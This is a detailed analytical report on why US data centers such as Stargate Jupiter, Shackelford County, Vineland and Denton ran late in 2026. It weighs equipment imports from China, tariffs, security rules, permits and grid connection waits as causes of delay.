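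That schedule is unclear because the reported dates differ. Operations were originally due to begin in late 2026, according to the public schedule. In June, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, and Wheatley's article gives the contract date as 2028. These dates could refer to different milestones, such as the first building and the whole campus. If so, Oracle could already be late for the first delivery but still on time for completion. The notice doesn't prove that Oracle expects to miss 2028, but a tenant confident of having power would have had little reason to send it.

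In October the developers changed the power plant again. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* describes the change as a refinement in response to regulators and the public. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that Bloom would use only 1,600 MW of the 2,462 MW it planned to install. That is 65%, so the lower output accounts for almost the entire 35% cut in emissions. Opponents asked why anyone would install 862 MW they did not intend to use. They also objected that Bloom had modeled emissions by testing a single 65 kW fuel cell and multiplying the result by 37,800.

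The department's lawyers said on 22 October that the revised application was "not ready for primetime". Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, cites a Bloomberg report that the developers gave up their right to a decision by 23 November rather than risk a refusal. On 3 November the developers and the department jointly asked to cancel the hearing planned for 7 December.

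Construction of the buildings, which doesn't require the air permit, continued throughout. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a 22 June image showing structural work but no completed roofs. By early November, some buildings on the campus were finished but had no power. The permit was still under review later that month. KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026) describes several lawsuits over how officials approved the project.

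The politics have also become less favorable. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data center projects on her first day in office. It isn't clear that a pause on new projects would stop a campus already under construction, but Haaland will choose who runs the department that decides on the permit. At the start of December, Jupiter had buildings and a customer but no air permit, pipeline or hearing date. The pipeline company's February 2027 date looks optimistic, and the SemiAnalysis forecast of first power in 2029 could prove too pessimistic if state officials relent on the half mile of land. Either way, Jupiter has missed its original date, and a faster supply of transformers would not have prevented the delay.

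### The expansion at Abilene, Texas

The expansion of the Stargate campus in Abilene was reported as canceled in March, although OpenAI had never firmly promised to build it. OpenAI's September 2025 announcement called the extra 600 MW a "potential expansion" and gave no opening date. Bloomberg put the proposed increase higher. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had been discussing an increase from about 1.2 GW to roughly 2.0 GW since mid-2025. The companies dropped only this preliminary plan, not a whole data center as the headline suggests.

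Bloomberg attributed the breakdown to difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its capacity needs. Relations between Oracle and Crusoe had also suffered after winter weather disrupted liquid cooling equipment and shut several buildings for days. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) adds The Information's explanation that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling its Rubin chips, and OpenAI would have been filling a new building with older chips.

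These explanations are compatible, since a long wait for power gives both a lender and a tenant reason to hesitate. But they come mostly from unnamed people and are much weaker evidence than the permit letters and pipeline filings for Jupiter. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" without addressing whether the expansion lease had fallen through. Late electrical equipment may have contributed to the year's wait, but none of these accounts gives it as a cause.

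Crusoe looked for another tenant. Nvidia gave it a $150 million deposit and helped it try to attract Meta, Bloomberg reported, but Microsoft took the site before the end of March. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that Crusoe would build two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant, bringing the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 GW. The increase of 900 MW over the original 1.2 GW is 50% larger than the expansion OpenAI had announced.

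Cleanview recorded the start of construction on a 450 MW building for Microsoft in October. Crusoe's first phase at Abilene took 15 months from the start of construction to operation, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*. At that pace, the Microsoft building would open around the beginning of 2028. No part of the expansion was due in 2026, so OpenAI's loss of it did not add to that year's shortfall.

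Work on the original campus continued, but accounts of its progress conflict. Epoch AI lists it as operational, with all 824 MW of its projected IT power in place, which would mean all eight buildings are finished. According to Kern's account of Oracle's September investor call, only six had been delivered by then. In March, Tom's Hardware expected the remaining buildings by mid-2026 and the Associated Press expected them by the end of the year. Whether the campus was late therefore depends on which account and which date one accepts.

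### Shackelford County, Texas

In August 2025, the developer Vantage announced its Frontier campus, with ten buildings and 1.4 GW of IT power. The site is about 20 km from Abilene and became part of Stargate the following month. SynMax (2025) doubted the schedule almost immediately, because delivery was planned for the second half of 2026 and its satellite monitoring found no cleared land.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times wrote in its April report on SynMax's images that all ten buildings were due in that half-year. But Epoch AI and Cleanview both list that date as the target for the first building only. If the ten buildings are the same size, Vantage had promised about 140 MW of IT power for 2026 rather than 1,400 MW. This makes Oracle's claim that the site was on time much more plausible than the Financial Times' account suggests.

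Analysts also disagreed about how much construction was visible:

| Image | Reading |
|---|---|
| SynMax, early April 2026 | Six cleared plots, one showing signs of development |
| Cleanview, 13 April 2026 | Five buildings going up, foundations for two more |
| Epoch AI, 14 April 2026 | Roofing underway on the first building |

Builders probably didn't go from one active plot to seven in less than two weeks. SynMax may have used an older image or required more progress before counting a building, or reports of its findings may have left out details. An undated image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* shows steel frames for three buildings, with roofing underway on one. The readings consistently show that one building was ahead of the others and the campus was far from complete.

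Cleanview's forecast was also close to SynMax's. Cleanview expected first power at Frontier between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, using Abilene as its benchmark. Abilene took 15 months from land clearing to first power. Builders began clearing land at Frontier in September 2025, so the same pace gives December 2026. Abilene took 12 months from the stage that Frontier had reached in April 2026, which gives April 2027.

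Epoch AI notes that Vantage's target date is for handing the finished building to its tenant, before the data center is fully operational. Vantage could therefore deliver the building in December, as promised, and a tracker based on whether it can run computers would still count it as late.

Frontier has no public plans to connect to the grid, so those computers need gas engines at the site. Cleanview saw no generating equipment there in April. The power company VoltaGrid had a permit for 709 MW, less than half of what the full campus needed. Epoch AI estimates the whole site at about 2 GW of facility power, or 200 MW a building, so the permit could have covered the first three buildings, enough for the 2026 promise, but not the later phases.

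In November, VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW, after Texas ended a two-month pause in approving such plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Oracle had announced its agreement with VoltaGrid for 2.3 GW of generation in October 2025, a month after the first land clearing. The engines' manufacturer, INNIO, called the resulting order its largest ever. Such early purchases protect large customers from long lead times, and the images and permits don't show that late engines or transformers held up the site.

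Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists no IT power online in early July. Cleanview's image from 18 October showed construction well underway, and the full power permit followed weeks later, so the campus was still under construction as December approached. It will be late if Vantage doesn't hand over the first building by the end of the year, and the October image doesn't show whether that will happen.

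Jupiter and Frontier both rely on their own power plants, which can avoid a long wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that this approach has been very expensive and slower than its backers expected. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building with its power equipment but no chips. A company that generates its own electricity also has to manage the permits and fuel supply that a utility would otherwise handle, and these caused the delay at Jupiter.

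### Vineland, New Jersey

DataOne, a developer with no previous US data centers, is building a 300 MW campus in Vineland for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It planned to deliver the first 50 MW building in four months by using precast concrete and assembling much of the equipment elsewhere.

The first problem was late equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by an executive on the project, who said late deliveries from a few suppliers had extended the four months to six. It's unclear from the account which parts were late, so they could have been transformers, cooling units or something ordinary.

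Installation then took much longer than DataOne had planned. Builders put up the shell quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work inside it was slow. In September the executive said delivery was imminent. Satellite images that month showed builders placing the first chillers (the machines that remove heat from the building), enough for 25 MW. On 15 December they were still installing the chillers for the other 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months.

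On those figures, the building was six or seven months late. Suppliers caused two months of the delay, and installation and commissioning caused most of the rest, so equipment was not the main cause. Even if all the equipment had arrived on time, the building would have taken about twice as long as DataOne had promised.

SynMax was more pessimistic. It flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 9 March 2026 and found that the first building looked physically complete but its rooftop cooling units were uniformly cold (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). A working data center of that size should give off obvious heat, so SynMax judged that the building was not yet energized.

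This conflicts with SemiAnalysis, where Knuhtsen and colleagues thought that roughly 25 MW was already energized in December and that the whole building was complete by February. The second claim is easier to reconcile with SynMax's images, because a building can have all its equipment and still be waiting for power or tests. SemiAnalysis inferred that capacity was available largely from the presence of chillers, while SynMax looked for the heat that running computers produce. SynMax's method is the better test of whether the building was operating, but its single flight can't rule out a temporary shutdown or a load too small to detect. SynMax was also advertising its drone service in the same post.

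If SynMax was right, the first building took at least a year from March 2025, and the delay was at least eight months. The supplier problem would then explain at most a quarter of the delay.

The second building is less ambiguous. DataOne needed it to reach 100 MW by the end of 2025, but SynMax dates the start of its construction to 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline. On 9 March it had steel columns and some wall panels, yet the project data that SynMax was checking listed both buildings as operational. Databases can evidently list capacity as operational too early, as well as show delays that are false.

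These observations date from spring 2026, so they can't show how much of the campus was running by December. At the time, the schedule in SynMax's post had the third building starting up in January 2027 and the other three between 2027 and 2029, so most of the 300 MW was not due until after 2026.

### Denton, Texas

Core Scientific's troubles at Denton also began well before 2026. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, the company said it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025. This covered all the sites CoreWeave had contracted, including Denton. One quarter later, Core Scientific planned to add 70 MW at Denton and promised CoreWeave 250 MW across its sites by the end of 2025. It is not clear from these statements how much of the 250 MW was to come from Denton.

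The company gave several reasons for delay over the following months. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that, in its results for the end of 2024, the company cited permitting problems, which it said it had resolved with CoreWeave. It also cited a redesign of the site's infrastructure after problems with Nvidia's GB200, the computing system it was preparing to house. In a quarterly filing in mid-2025, it also reported weather and construction delays and moved delivery towards the end of the year.

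Satellite images from 29 October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers. With two months left, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target and warned their clients that CoreWeave's capacity would be late. The missing chillers are good evidence that the buildings were unfinished, but they don't show whether a supplier was late or the buildings weren't ready for them.

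Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that an exploding transformer caused some of the supply trouble, though the reasons they quote from the company's filings don't include a transformer. An explosion would be an equipment failure rather than a late delivery, but a shortage could still have made the consequences worse, since a replacement for even a small transformer took most of a year to arrive on average in 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues think a more experienced operator would have allowed for most of these problems in its schedule.

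The October 2025 images are too old to show Denton's condition in December 2026. The delay can't count as a shortfall in 2026 capacity unless Core Scientific had announced a new date in 2026. If some of the 250 MW opened in early 2026 instead, it would have added to that year's total.

### How much equipment contributed

Electrical equipment was not the decisive cause in any of the five cases. It may have contributed at Denton and at Vineland, where parts arrived late but no source identifies them. At Jupiter, the uncertain supply of turbines might have caused a delay later, but the developers abandoned the turbines first. No available evidence links equipment to the changes at Abilene or Shackelford County.

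Five selected cases cannot show what share of delays nationwide any one cause accounts for. These five became well known because they were large, contested or visibly late, and permit disputes leave a public record, unlike a missing breaker. Much of the evidence for Jupiter and nearly all of it for Denton comes from SemiAnalysis, which was arguing against Bloomberg's explanation. OpenAI and Oracle can also secure equipment earlier than a small developer can, so their projects are a poor test of the claim that shortages mainly hurt newcomers. The cases are more useful as evidence that a late data center isn't necessarily waiting for a transformer.

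| Project | Original promise | Main known cause | Part played by equipment | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | About 2.2 GW, first operations in late 2026 | Air permit and gas pipeline | Not decisive; turbines unsecured | Buildings without power, permit undecided (November 2026) |
| Abilene expansion | A "potential" 600 MW, no date | Financing and OpenAI's change of plans | No known part | 450 MW building underway for Microsoft (October 2026) |
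| Shackelford County | First of ten buildings in late 2026 | Ambitious schedule | No known part | Under construction, full power permit granted (November 2026) |
| Vineland | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | Unrealistic schedule, slow installation | Late deliveries of unnamed parts added about two months | First building complete but cold, second at steel stage (March 2026) |
| Denton | Part of 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Permits, redesign, weather and construction | May have contributed | Several buildings without chillers (October 2025) |

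## How far the build depends on imported and Chinese equipment

None of the five projects was waiting mainly for a transformer, but Bloomberg's argument was about the country as a whole. Its feature opened by linking the delays to the country's reliance on imported electrical equipment (Bloomberg, 2026). Trade figures are fairly good evidence of where the equipment comes from, but much weaker evidence of why data centers are late, because a builder can import every transformer and still open on time.

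### Two sets of trade figures

US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by Bloomberg and reported by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg also reported that China supplied over 40% of US battery imports and around 30% of imports in certain transformer and switchgear categories. *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, attributes these shares to Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University. The largest suppliers of high-power transformers, however, were Canada, Mexico and South Korea.

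*America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, published by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby group for American producers, puts combined imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries at $33.2 billion in 2020 and $77.1 billion in 2025. Over the same years, China's direct share of imports fell from about 27% to 10% for transformers and from 14% to 6% for switchgear. For lithium-ion batteries it rose from 44% to 59%, after peaking at 71% in 2023.

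Multiplying China's share of each category by the category's value gives about $16.7 billion for 2025, or 22% of the total, compared with about 25% in 2020. Batteries account for roughly 70% of China's amount. Excluding batteries, China's share in 2025 is about 9%.

The Coalition for a Prosperous America campaigns for tariffs, so it gains from showing that imports are large and risky. In February 2026 it applauded reports that the Trump administration was considering new tariffs on batteries and power grid equipment. Its battery figures come from the US Census Bureau, though, and its finding that China's share of transformers and switchgear has fallen doesn't help its case. It is less careful with totals, giving transformer imports for 2025 as $30 billion in one passage and $35.4 billion in another. Only the larger number is consistent with the $77.1 billion figure.

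### Why estimates of China's share differ so much

Other sources put China's share far below or far above Bloomberg's figure. Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) puts it at 3% of US transformer imports by value. In *Power Surge* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, puts it at over half for low-voltage transformers.

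| Source | Period | Transformers | Switchgear | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware | – | Near 30% in some categories | Near 30% in some categories | Over 40% |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | – | Over half of low-voltage units | – | Over half of storage systems |
| Coalition for a Prosperous America | 2025 | 10% | 6% | 59% of lithium-ion |
| Rystad Energy | Year to June 2026 | 3% | Under 1% of high-voltage breakers | 50% of lithium-ion |

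Much of the difference comes from what each source counts as a transformer. The Coalition used a customs heading that also includes power converters, from phone chargers to the power supplies inside servers. The four largest suppliers under that heading are Mexico, China, Thailand and Japan. Canada and South Korea, which both Bloomberg and Rystad name as leading suppliers, are not among them, so the Coalition's total probably includes a lot of electronics that have little to do with substations. Rystad discusses inverters separately and seems to have used a narrower category. China could well supply half of the small transformers but hardly any of the large ones.

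The battery shares are easier to reconcile because China's share of lithium-ion imports has been falling, from 69% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 50% in the year to June 2026. Bloomberg's figure may also cover other kinds of battery. None of these figures is China's share of data center batteries, since lithium-ion imports also go into cars and grid storage. The Coalition reports that older lead-acid batteries meet roughly 90% of US demand for uninterruptible power supplies, including those in data centers. Lead-acid batteries create a different dependence on China because they need antimony, and China restricted and then banned antimony shipments to the US in 2024–25.

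China's part in the transformer trade looks much larger when counted in units instead of dollars. The Coalition puts all transformer imports from China at $3.6 billion in 2025, or about $3 billion over ten months. Even if that were all spent on high-power transformers, the 8,000 units would have cost an average of about $375,000 each. The main transformer for a large campus costs millions, so most of the 8,000 must have been much smaller. They could also have been worth far less than $3 billion in total. Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* gives an average price of about $28,200 for all the transformers China exports, and 8,000 at that price would cost only $226 million. The number of Chinese units could therefore increase fivefold while China's share of the dollar value fell.

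Some Chinese equipment may also reach the US through other countries. Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and US imports of transformers from Vietnam grew by $1.4 billion. The Coalition considers this near match a sign that exporters are rerouting Chinese goods to avoid tariffs, but it could also reflect Vietnamese factories buying Chinese parts to make their own products. In Thailand, the Coalition finds both new local production and rerouting.

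China's share of US transformer imports is well below its 2020 level of 27%, even with a generous allowance for Chinese goods rerouted through other countries. Counting all $1.4 billion of imports from Vietnam as Chinese, plus $1.1 billion for Thailand to match the growth in Chinese exports to Thailand, raises the share from 10% to about 17%.

The Coalition found no such problem with Mexican switchgear. Mexico shipped $41.5 billion of it to the US over the period and bought only $0.46 billion from China. This rules out large-scale rerouting of finished switchgear, but Mexican factories could still be using Chinese components.

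### Dependence on imports and dependence on China

The US depends on imports for its largest transformers. Wood Mackenzie expected foreign factories to supply 80% of the large high-voltage units that power plants and transmission lines needed in one year, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. About two thirds of the battery cells that Americans installed in 2025 were also imported, according to the Coalition.

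Direct dependence on China is much smaller for transformers, but it may be concentrated among data centers. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie says in Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* that the US has historically relied little on China for large power transformers, but that Chinese imports have quadrupled since 2023, in step with data center demand. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment set to worsen critical transformer shortage*, he says data centers have been using Chinese units to shorten their waits, particularly for transformers above 100 megavolt-amperes, a size that can serve roughly 100 MW. Utilities have mostly avoided Chinese suppliers. The Coalition, however, says utilities bought the 8,000 Chinese transformers. Boucher's account is more convincing because he works for the firm that compiled the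 8,000 figure.

Even a small Chinese share of supply can matter when transformers are already scarce. Suppose American buyers want 100 large transformers and can get 85, which matches Wood Mackenzie's estimate of a 15% shortage in 2026. If 80% of the 85 are imports and China supplies 3% of those, losing the Chinese units raises the shortage from 15% to 17%. If China supplies 10%, the shortage rises to about 22%. These estimates are rough because the 3% and 10% are shares of value and cover transformers of all sizes. But if most of the lost units were going to data centers, the added shortage would fall mainly on them.

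China's role in materials is harder to replace. It produces 99% of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the main type in grid storage, according to the Coalition. American and Korean battery makers may therefore still depend on China. Dvorkin also lists copper and electrical steel as dependencies.

### Tariffs and security restrictions

Importers of grid equipment pay a tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. President Trump changed the rules in a proclamation of 2 April 2026, the day after Bloomberg's feature. EY's *Proclamation issued to adjust Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminum, copper* (2026) explains that the tariffs now apply to the full value of products containing steel, aluminum or copper. According to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*, the rate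 for grid equipment is 15%, or the normal tariff if that is higher, until the end of 2027, and then 25%. Equipment made with American metal has a reduced rate of 10%.

A 15% tariff on electrical equipment is unlikely to stop a data center from being built. The equipment makes up less than a tenth of the cost, so the tariff adds less than 1.5% to the total, even if the builder imports all of it. A 25% tariff would add less than 2.5%.

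Chinese batteries face a separate tariff under Section 301, a law aimed at unfair trade practices. The rate on batteries for uses other than electric vehicles rose from 7.5% to 25% on 1 January 2026. SteelOrbis' *US excludes most steel products from proposed Section 301 tariffs* describes a proposal for more Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, including China, South Korea and Japan, with rates of up to 35% outside China. In early December it was still a proposal, open for public comment until 5 January 2027. It would exempt steel products and derivatives already subject to the Section 232 tariff. That might spare Korean transformers, but the notice for China doesn't clearly include the exemption.

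Security rules could do more damage than tariffs, because the government can use them to block purchases. On 26 August Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, which consists of the high-voltage grid and the power plants needed to keep it stable. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers substation transformers, high-voltage breakers and battery storage, among many other items. Many sources call it Executive Order 14421, although it is numbered 14420 on the White House's page.

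The order prohibits a new purchase only if the energy secretary determines that a covered foreign entity is involved and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The secretary can also approve suppliers in advance or require owners to remove equipment they have already installed. Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026), a law firm's update, gives 24 December as the deadline for the rules. Until the rules are published, builders can't know which Chinese products they will still be able to buy.

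In its announcement about the order, Wood Mackenzie describes China as the source of almost all bulk-power imports since the start of 2025, but this seems to refer only to imports from the 24 countries that the order could affect. If it covered all imports, it would contradict every transformer share in the table. Boucher told Latitude Media that 99.9% of the import value at stake traces back to China.

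It is also unclear how far the order reaches into a data center. The order includes transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more but excludes local distribution. Boucher first read it as stopping at the substation transformer, which means it would cover the large transformer where power enters a campus but not the smaller ones beside each building. Rystad notes that the order also lists uninterruptible power supplies for critical infrastructure and concludes that it extends to the batteries data centers use for backup.

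A strict rule would hurt battery supply most. South Korea supplies 15% of US lithium-ion imports and Japan 13%, so neither could quickly replace China's 50%. Geoffrey Hebertson of Rystad warns that a broad definition of Chinese ownership could also cover factories in South Korea and Mexico that use Chinese components or capital. Boucher does not expect the government to remove every Chinese battery, because he estimates that this would mean removing 95% of American storage systems.

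Some buyers may be able to use Chinese hardware without the security risk. Canary Media describes the option of buying basic equipment from China and its controls and software elsewhere, though some battery makers make it hard to replace their control systems.

Other restrictions overlap with the order. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of Chinese power inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. Battery projects seeking federal tax credits must get at least 60% of the value of their battery materials from outside a group of prohibited foreign companies, and that threshold rises each year. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* reports that the administration is considering a ban on Chinese equipment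 used in data centers themselves.

### When new American factories will help

New transformer factories will open too late to supply the projects in Bloomberg's feature. Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, for example, is due to open in 2028. The tariff on imported grid equipment rises to 25% the same year, so if the plant opens late, buyers would pay more for imports before it adds any domestic supply.

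Federal money will take at least as long to have an effect. Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Energy funds $237 million to strengthen domestic electric grid supply chains* describes a program for American-made components and refurbished equipment. Full applications are due in February 2027, and construction and hiring would come after the awards. The $237 million is about 0.3% of what the US spent on imported transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries in 2025.

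Battery manufacturing has grown faster. The Coalition reports that US capacity to assemble complete storage systems rose from 7 gigawatt-hours a year in 2023 to roughly 70 by early 2026. Capacity to make the cells inside them went from zero in 2024 to 20 gigawatt-hours, about a third of what the domestic market needs. General Motors and LG Energy Solution expect to make lithium iron phosphate cells together in the US from 2027, and Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a Kentucky plant using technology licensed from China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker. But these factories will have to import cathode material for at least the first few years, because no large producer outside China makes it.

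### How builders get around the shortage

The most reliable way to get equipment on time is to order it early. Crusoe won the Abilene contract by promising to power part of the site within a year of starting construction. Its co-founder, Cully Cavness, told Bloomberg he credited early orders, some of which arrived before new trade barriers. Amazon and Microsoft also said they plan electrical equipment purchases ahead of construction. Equinix, a data center developer, pointed to its investment in a switchgear factory.

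Early orders usually require deposits, which many smaller developers struggle to pay. A large builder can also send a transformer to whichever of its sites needs it first.

Builders in a hurry have also found unusual ways to get transformers. Crusoe has refurbished some from closed power plants, according to the Coalition. Hitachi Energy moved two transformers, each weighing more than 80 tonnes, from its factory in Łódź to Warsaw and flew them to Chicago for a data center on an Antonov An-124, one of the world's largest cargo planes, Rzeczpospolita reports. Flying saves the weeks of an ocean voyage but doesn't shorten the years of waiting for the factory, so it makes sense only when a site is nearly ready and every week of delay is expensive.

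Prefabricated units save time during construction. A supplier installs switchgear, power supplies and sometimes a transformer in a steel enclosure and tests them together while other crews put up the building, which leaves electricians with less to do on site. But the supplier still needs the same breakers and transformers, so prefabrication doesn't solve a shortage of parts. DataOne's first building at Vineland fell behind schedule even with prefabrication.

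Buying Chinese transformers is another way to shorten the wait. China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, according to the China Electricity Council official quoted by Yicai. A builder with no contacts there can use a broker to look for spare units and open factory slots. US utility executives who visited one Chinese factory in January 2026 found that about half the transformers on the floor were going to the US, according to the Coalition. This is only one factory, but it fits Boucher's account of rising demand. The August order makes buying from China riskier, since the energy secretary could later require an owner to replace the unit.

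### Whether import trouble caused most of the delays

Bloomberg called the equipment shortage "one big reason" for the delays and didn't estimate how many it caused. Five days later, GlobeSt went further, writing that almost half of the year's data centers were likely to be delayed or canceled because much of the equipment comes from China. The Coalition also attributed more to equipment than its source did. It cites SynMax's finding that nearly 40% of projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, but its summary changes this to roughly 40% of planned capacity facing delays "tied to equipment and power availability", although SynMax's estimate covered delays from any cause.

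A shortage of equipment also doesn't necessarily mean that imports are the problem. American factories have long queues too, and the builders who bought Chinese transformers for their data centers did so because they could get them sooner. Foreign equipment was evidently still reaching the US in large amounts. Imports of the three kinds of equipment more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and Wood Mackenzie's estimate of the power transformer shortage fell from 30% in 2025 to 15% in 2026.

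The timing of the restrictions also weakens the claim. With average wait times, a builder opening a data center in December 2026 had to order its power transformer by the middle of 2024. The August 2026 order came more than two years later, and its rules had not taken effect by early December. The April tariff could raise the price of equipment arriving in 2026, but it would rarely lead a builder to refuse delivery for a nearly finished project. Tariffs in 2025 are a more plausible cause. Combined rates on Chinese servers and computing equipment passed 100% in April of that year, according to the Coalition, and some builders may have postponed orders for electrical equipment until the rates settled.

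An earlier, similar order on grid equipment, which Trump issued in May 2020, may have had a larger effect. President Biden later suspended it, but Boucher says utilities have been reluctant to buy from China ever since. Utilities that avoid China, which makes most of the world's transformers, have to join data center builders in the queues at Korean, Mexican and American factories. This could have been lengthening waits for years, including for the equipment that utilities need to connect new sites. Wood Mackenzie doesn't estimate how much longer the waits became, and this effect would be hard to separate from the surge in demand.

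There is strong evidence that the build relies on imports, though for transformers and switchgear it relies far more on Mexico, South Korea and Canada than on China. There is no good evidence that import problems caused most of the delays in 2026, but they are a bigger threat to later projects. A data center due in 2028 may still need to order its batteries and main transformer, and its developer will have to choose suppliers under whatever rules the Energy Department publishes.

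## Grid connections, permits, labor and money as causes of delay

A developer that has received every transformer it ordered can still be unable to open a data center because it lacks a grid connection, a permit, electricians or a loan. There is national evidence that each of these problems delays projects, but most of it comes from people who see only one stage of a project, and some of it concerns data centers due well after 2026.

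### How long a grid connection takes

Obikwelu notes in *The New Large-Load Compact* that a developer may want grid power in one or two years, while the utility may need several to finish the studies, obtain transformers, build substations and arrange generation. Kahrl and Frick (2026) explain in *Speed to Power*, a report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that even a 10 MW site may need separate studies by a local utility, a transmission utility and the regional grid operator. When they wrote in June, only three grid operators had a process designed for large customers.

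That month FERC, the federal regulator, ordered six regional operators to show that their rules connect large customers quickly and protect other customers from the cost. In *Large Load Reform*, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist compared each operator's existing rules with FERC's five criteria and found them plausibly good enough in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect reform to take several years, too late to help sites due in 2026.

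The longest commonly quoted wait for a grid connection is seven years. The figure dates from 2024, when Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that connections would take one to three years longer than before. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* reports that the total could reach seven years, but only for sites above 100 MW and not for projects Dominion had already evaluated. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average wait there for 100 MW, although it was the maximum. Dominion's longest waits were already at least four years before the warning, so a large site due to open in 2026 had probably applied by 2022, and many such sites would have been exempt from the added delay.

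Other long waits apply to projects that supply power, not to data centers. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found that generation and storage projects wait three to four years in Texas and in PJM, the grid that covers 13 mostly eastern states. Quartz (2026) cites an average of more than eight years for power plants in PJM to go from application to commercial operation. The consultancy KPMG puts delays for large electricity customers, such as data centers, at up to four years.

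| Region | Wait | What is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | New data center requests above 100 MW |
| Main data center markets (JLL) | Over 4 years on average | Data centers |
| US (KPMG) | Up to 4 years | Large electricity customers |
| Texas and PJM (Carbon Direct) | 3–4 years | Power plants and storage |
| PJM (Quartz) | Over 8 years on average | Power plants |

The queue for power plants still affects data centers, because a utility needs enough generation to serve them. PJM's summer 2026 capacity auction fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*. Even a signed agreement may not guarantee a data center power. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that large customers had signed construction or supply agreements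 for 183 GW, but 58% of that was with utilities that own only the wires and don't have to make sure there is enough generation.

Wood Mackenzie also found that developers added 25 GW to the US pipeline in the fourth quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the third. Its analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel attributed the drop to queues for grid connections. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) took it as a sign that data center development was slowing. But the 25 GW was all new plans, and was about three times the 8.5 GW that Goldman Sachs counted as opening in all of 2025. Hertz-Shargel said developers had turned to the projects they already had, which could speed up openings. The drop is good evidence that the grid affects what developers plan, but it is little help in estimating how many 2026 sites were late.

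### On-site power and its limits

Thomas's Cleanview report *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 US data centers, totaling about 90 GW, that plan to generate their own power. Developers announced 92% of these projects after the start of 2025.

The method has worked at four sites, where about 2 GW was running by mid-2026. Three quarters of that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, which brought dozens of mobile gas turbines to its two sites near Memphis. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage data center in Virginia that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility couldn't connect it for many years.

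Of the other 88 GW, only about 1.1 GW was under construction, while 36% of the total had permits and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expected roughly 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. The upper figure looks unlikely because about 10 GW would have to open in 2027.

Developers who generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection can still face a wait for equipment. Thomas reports that the large, efficient gas turbines a utility would buy have long lead times and are mostly unavailable. Developers have turned to truck-mounted generators, ship engines and turbines based on jet engines. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product.

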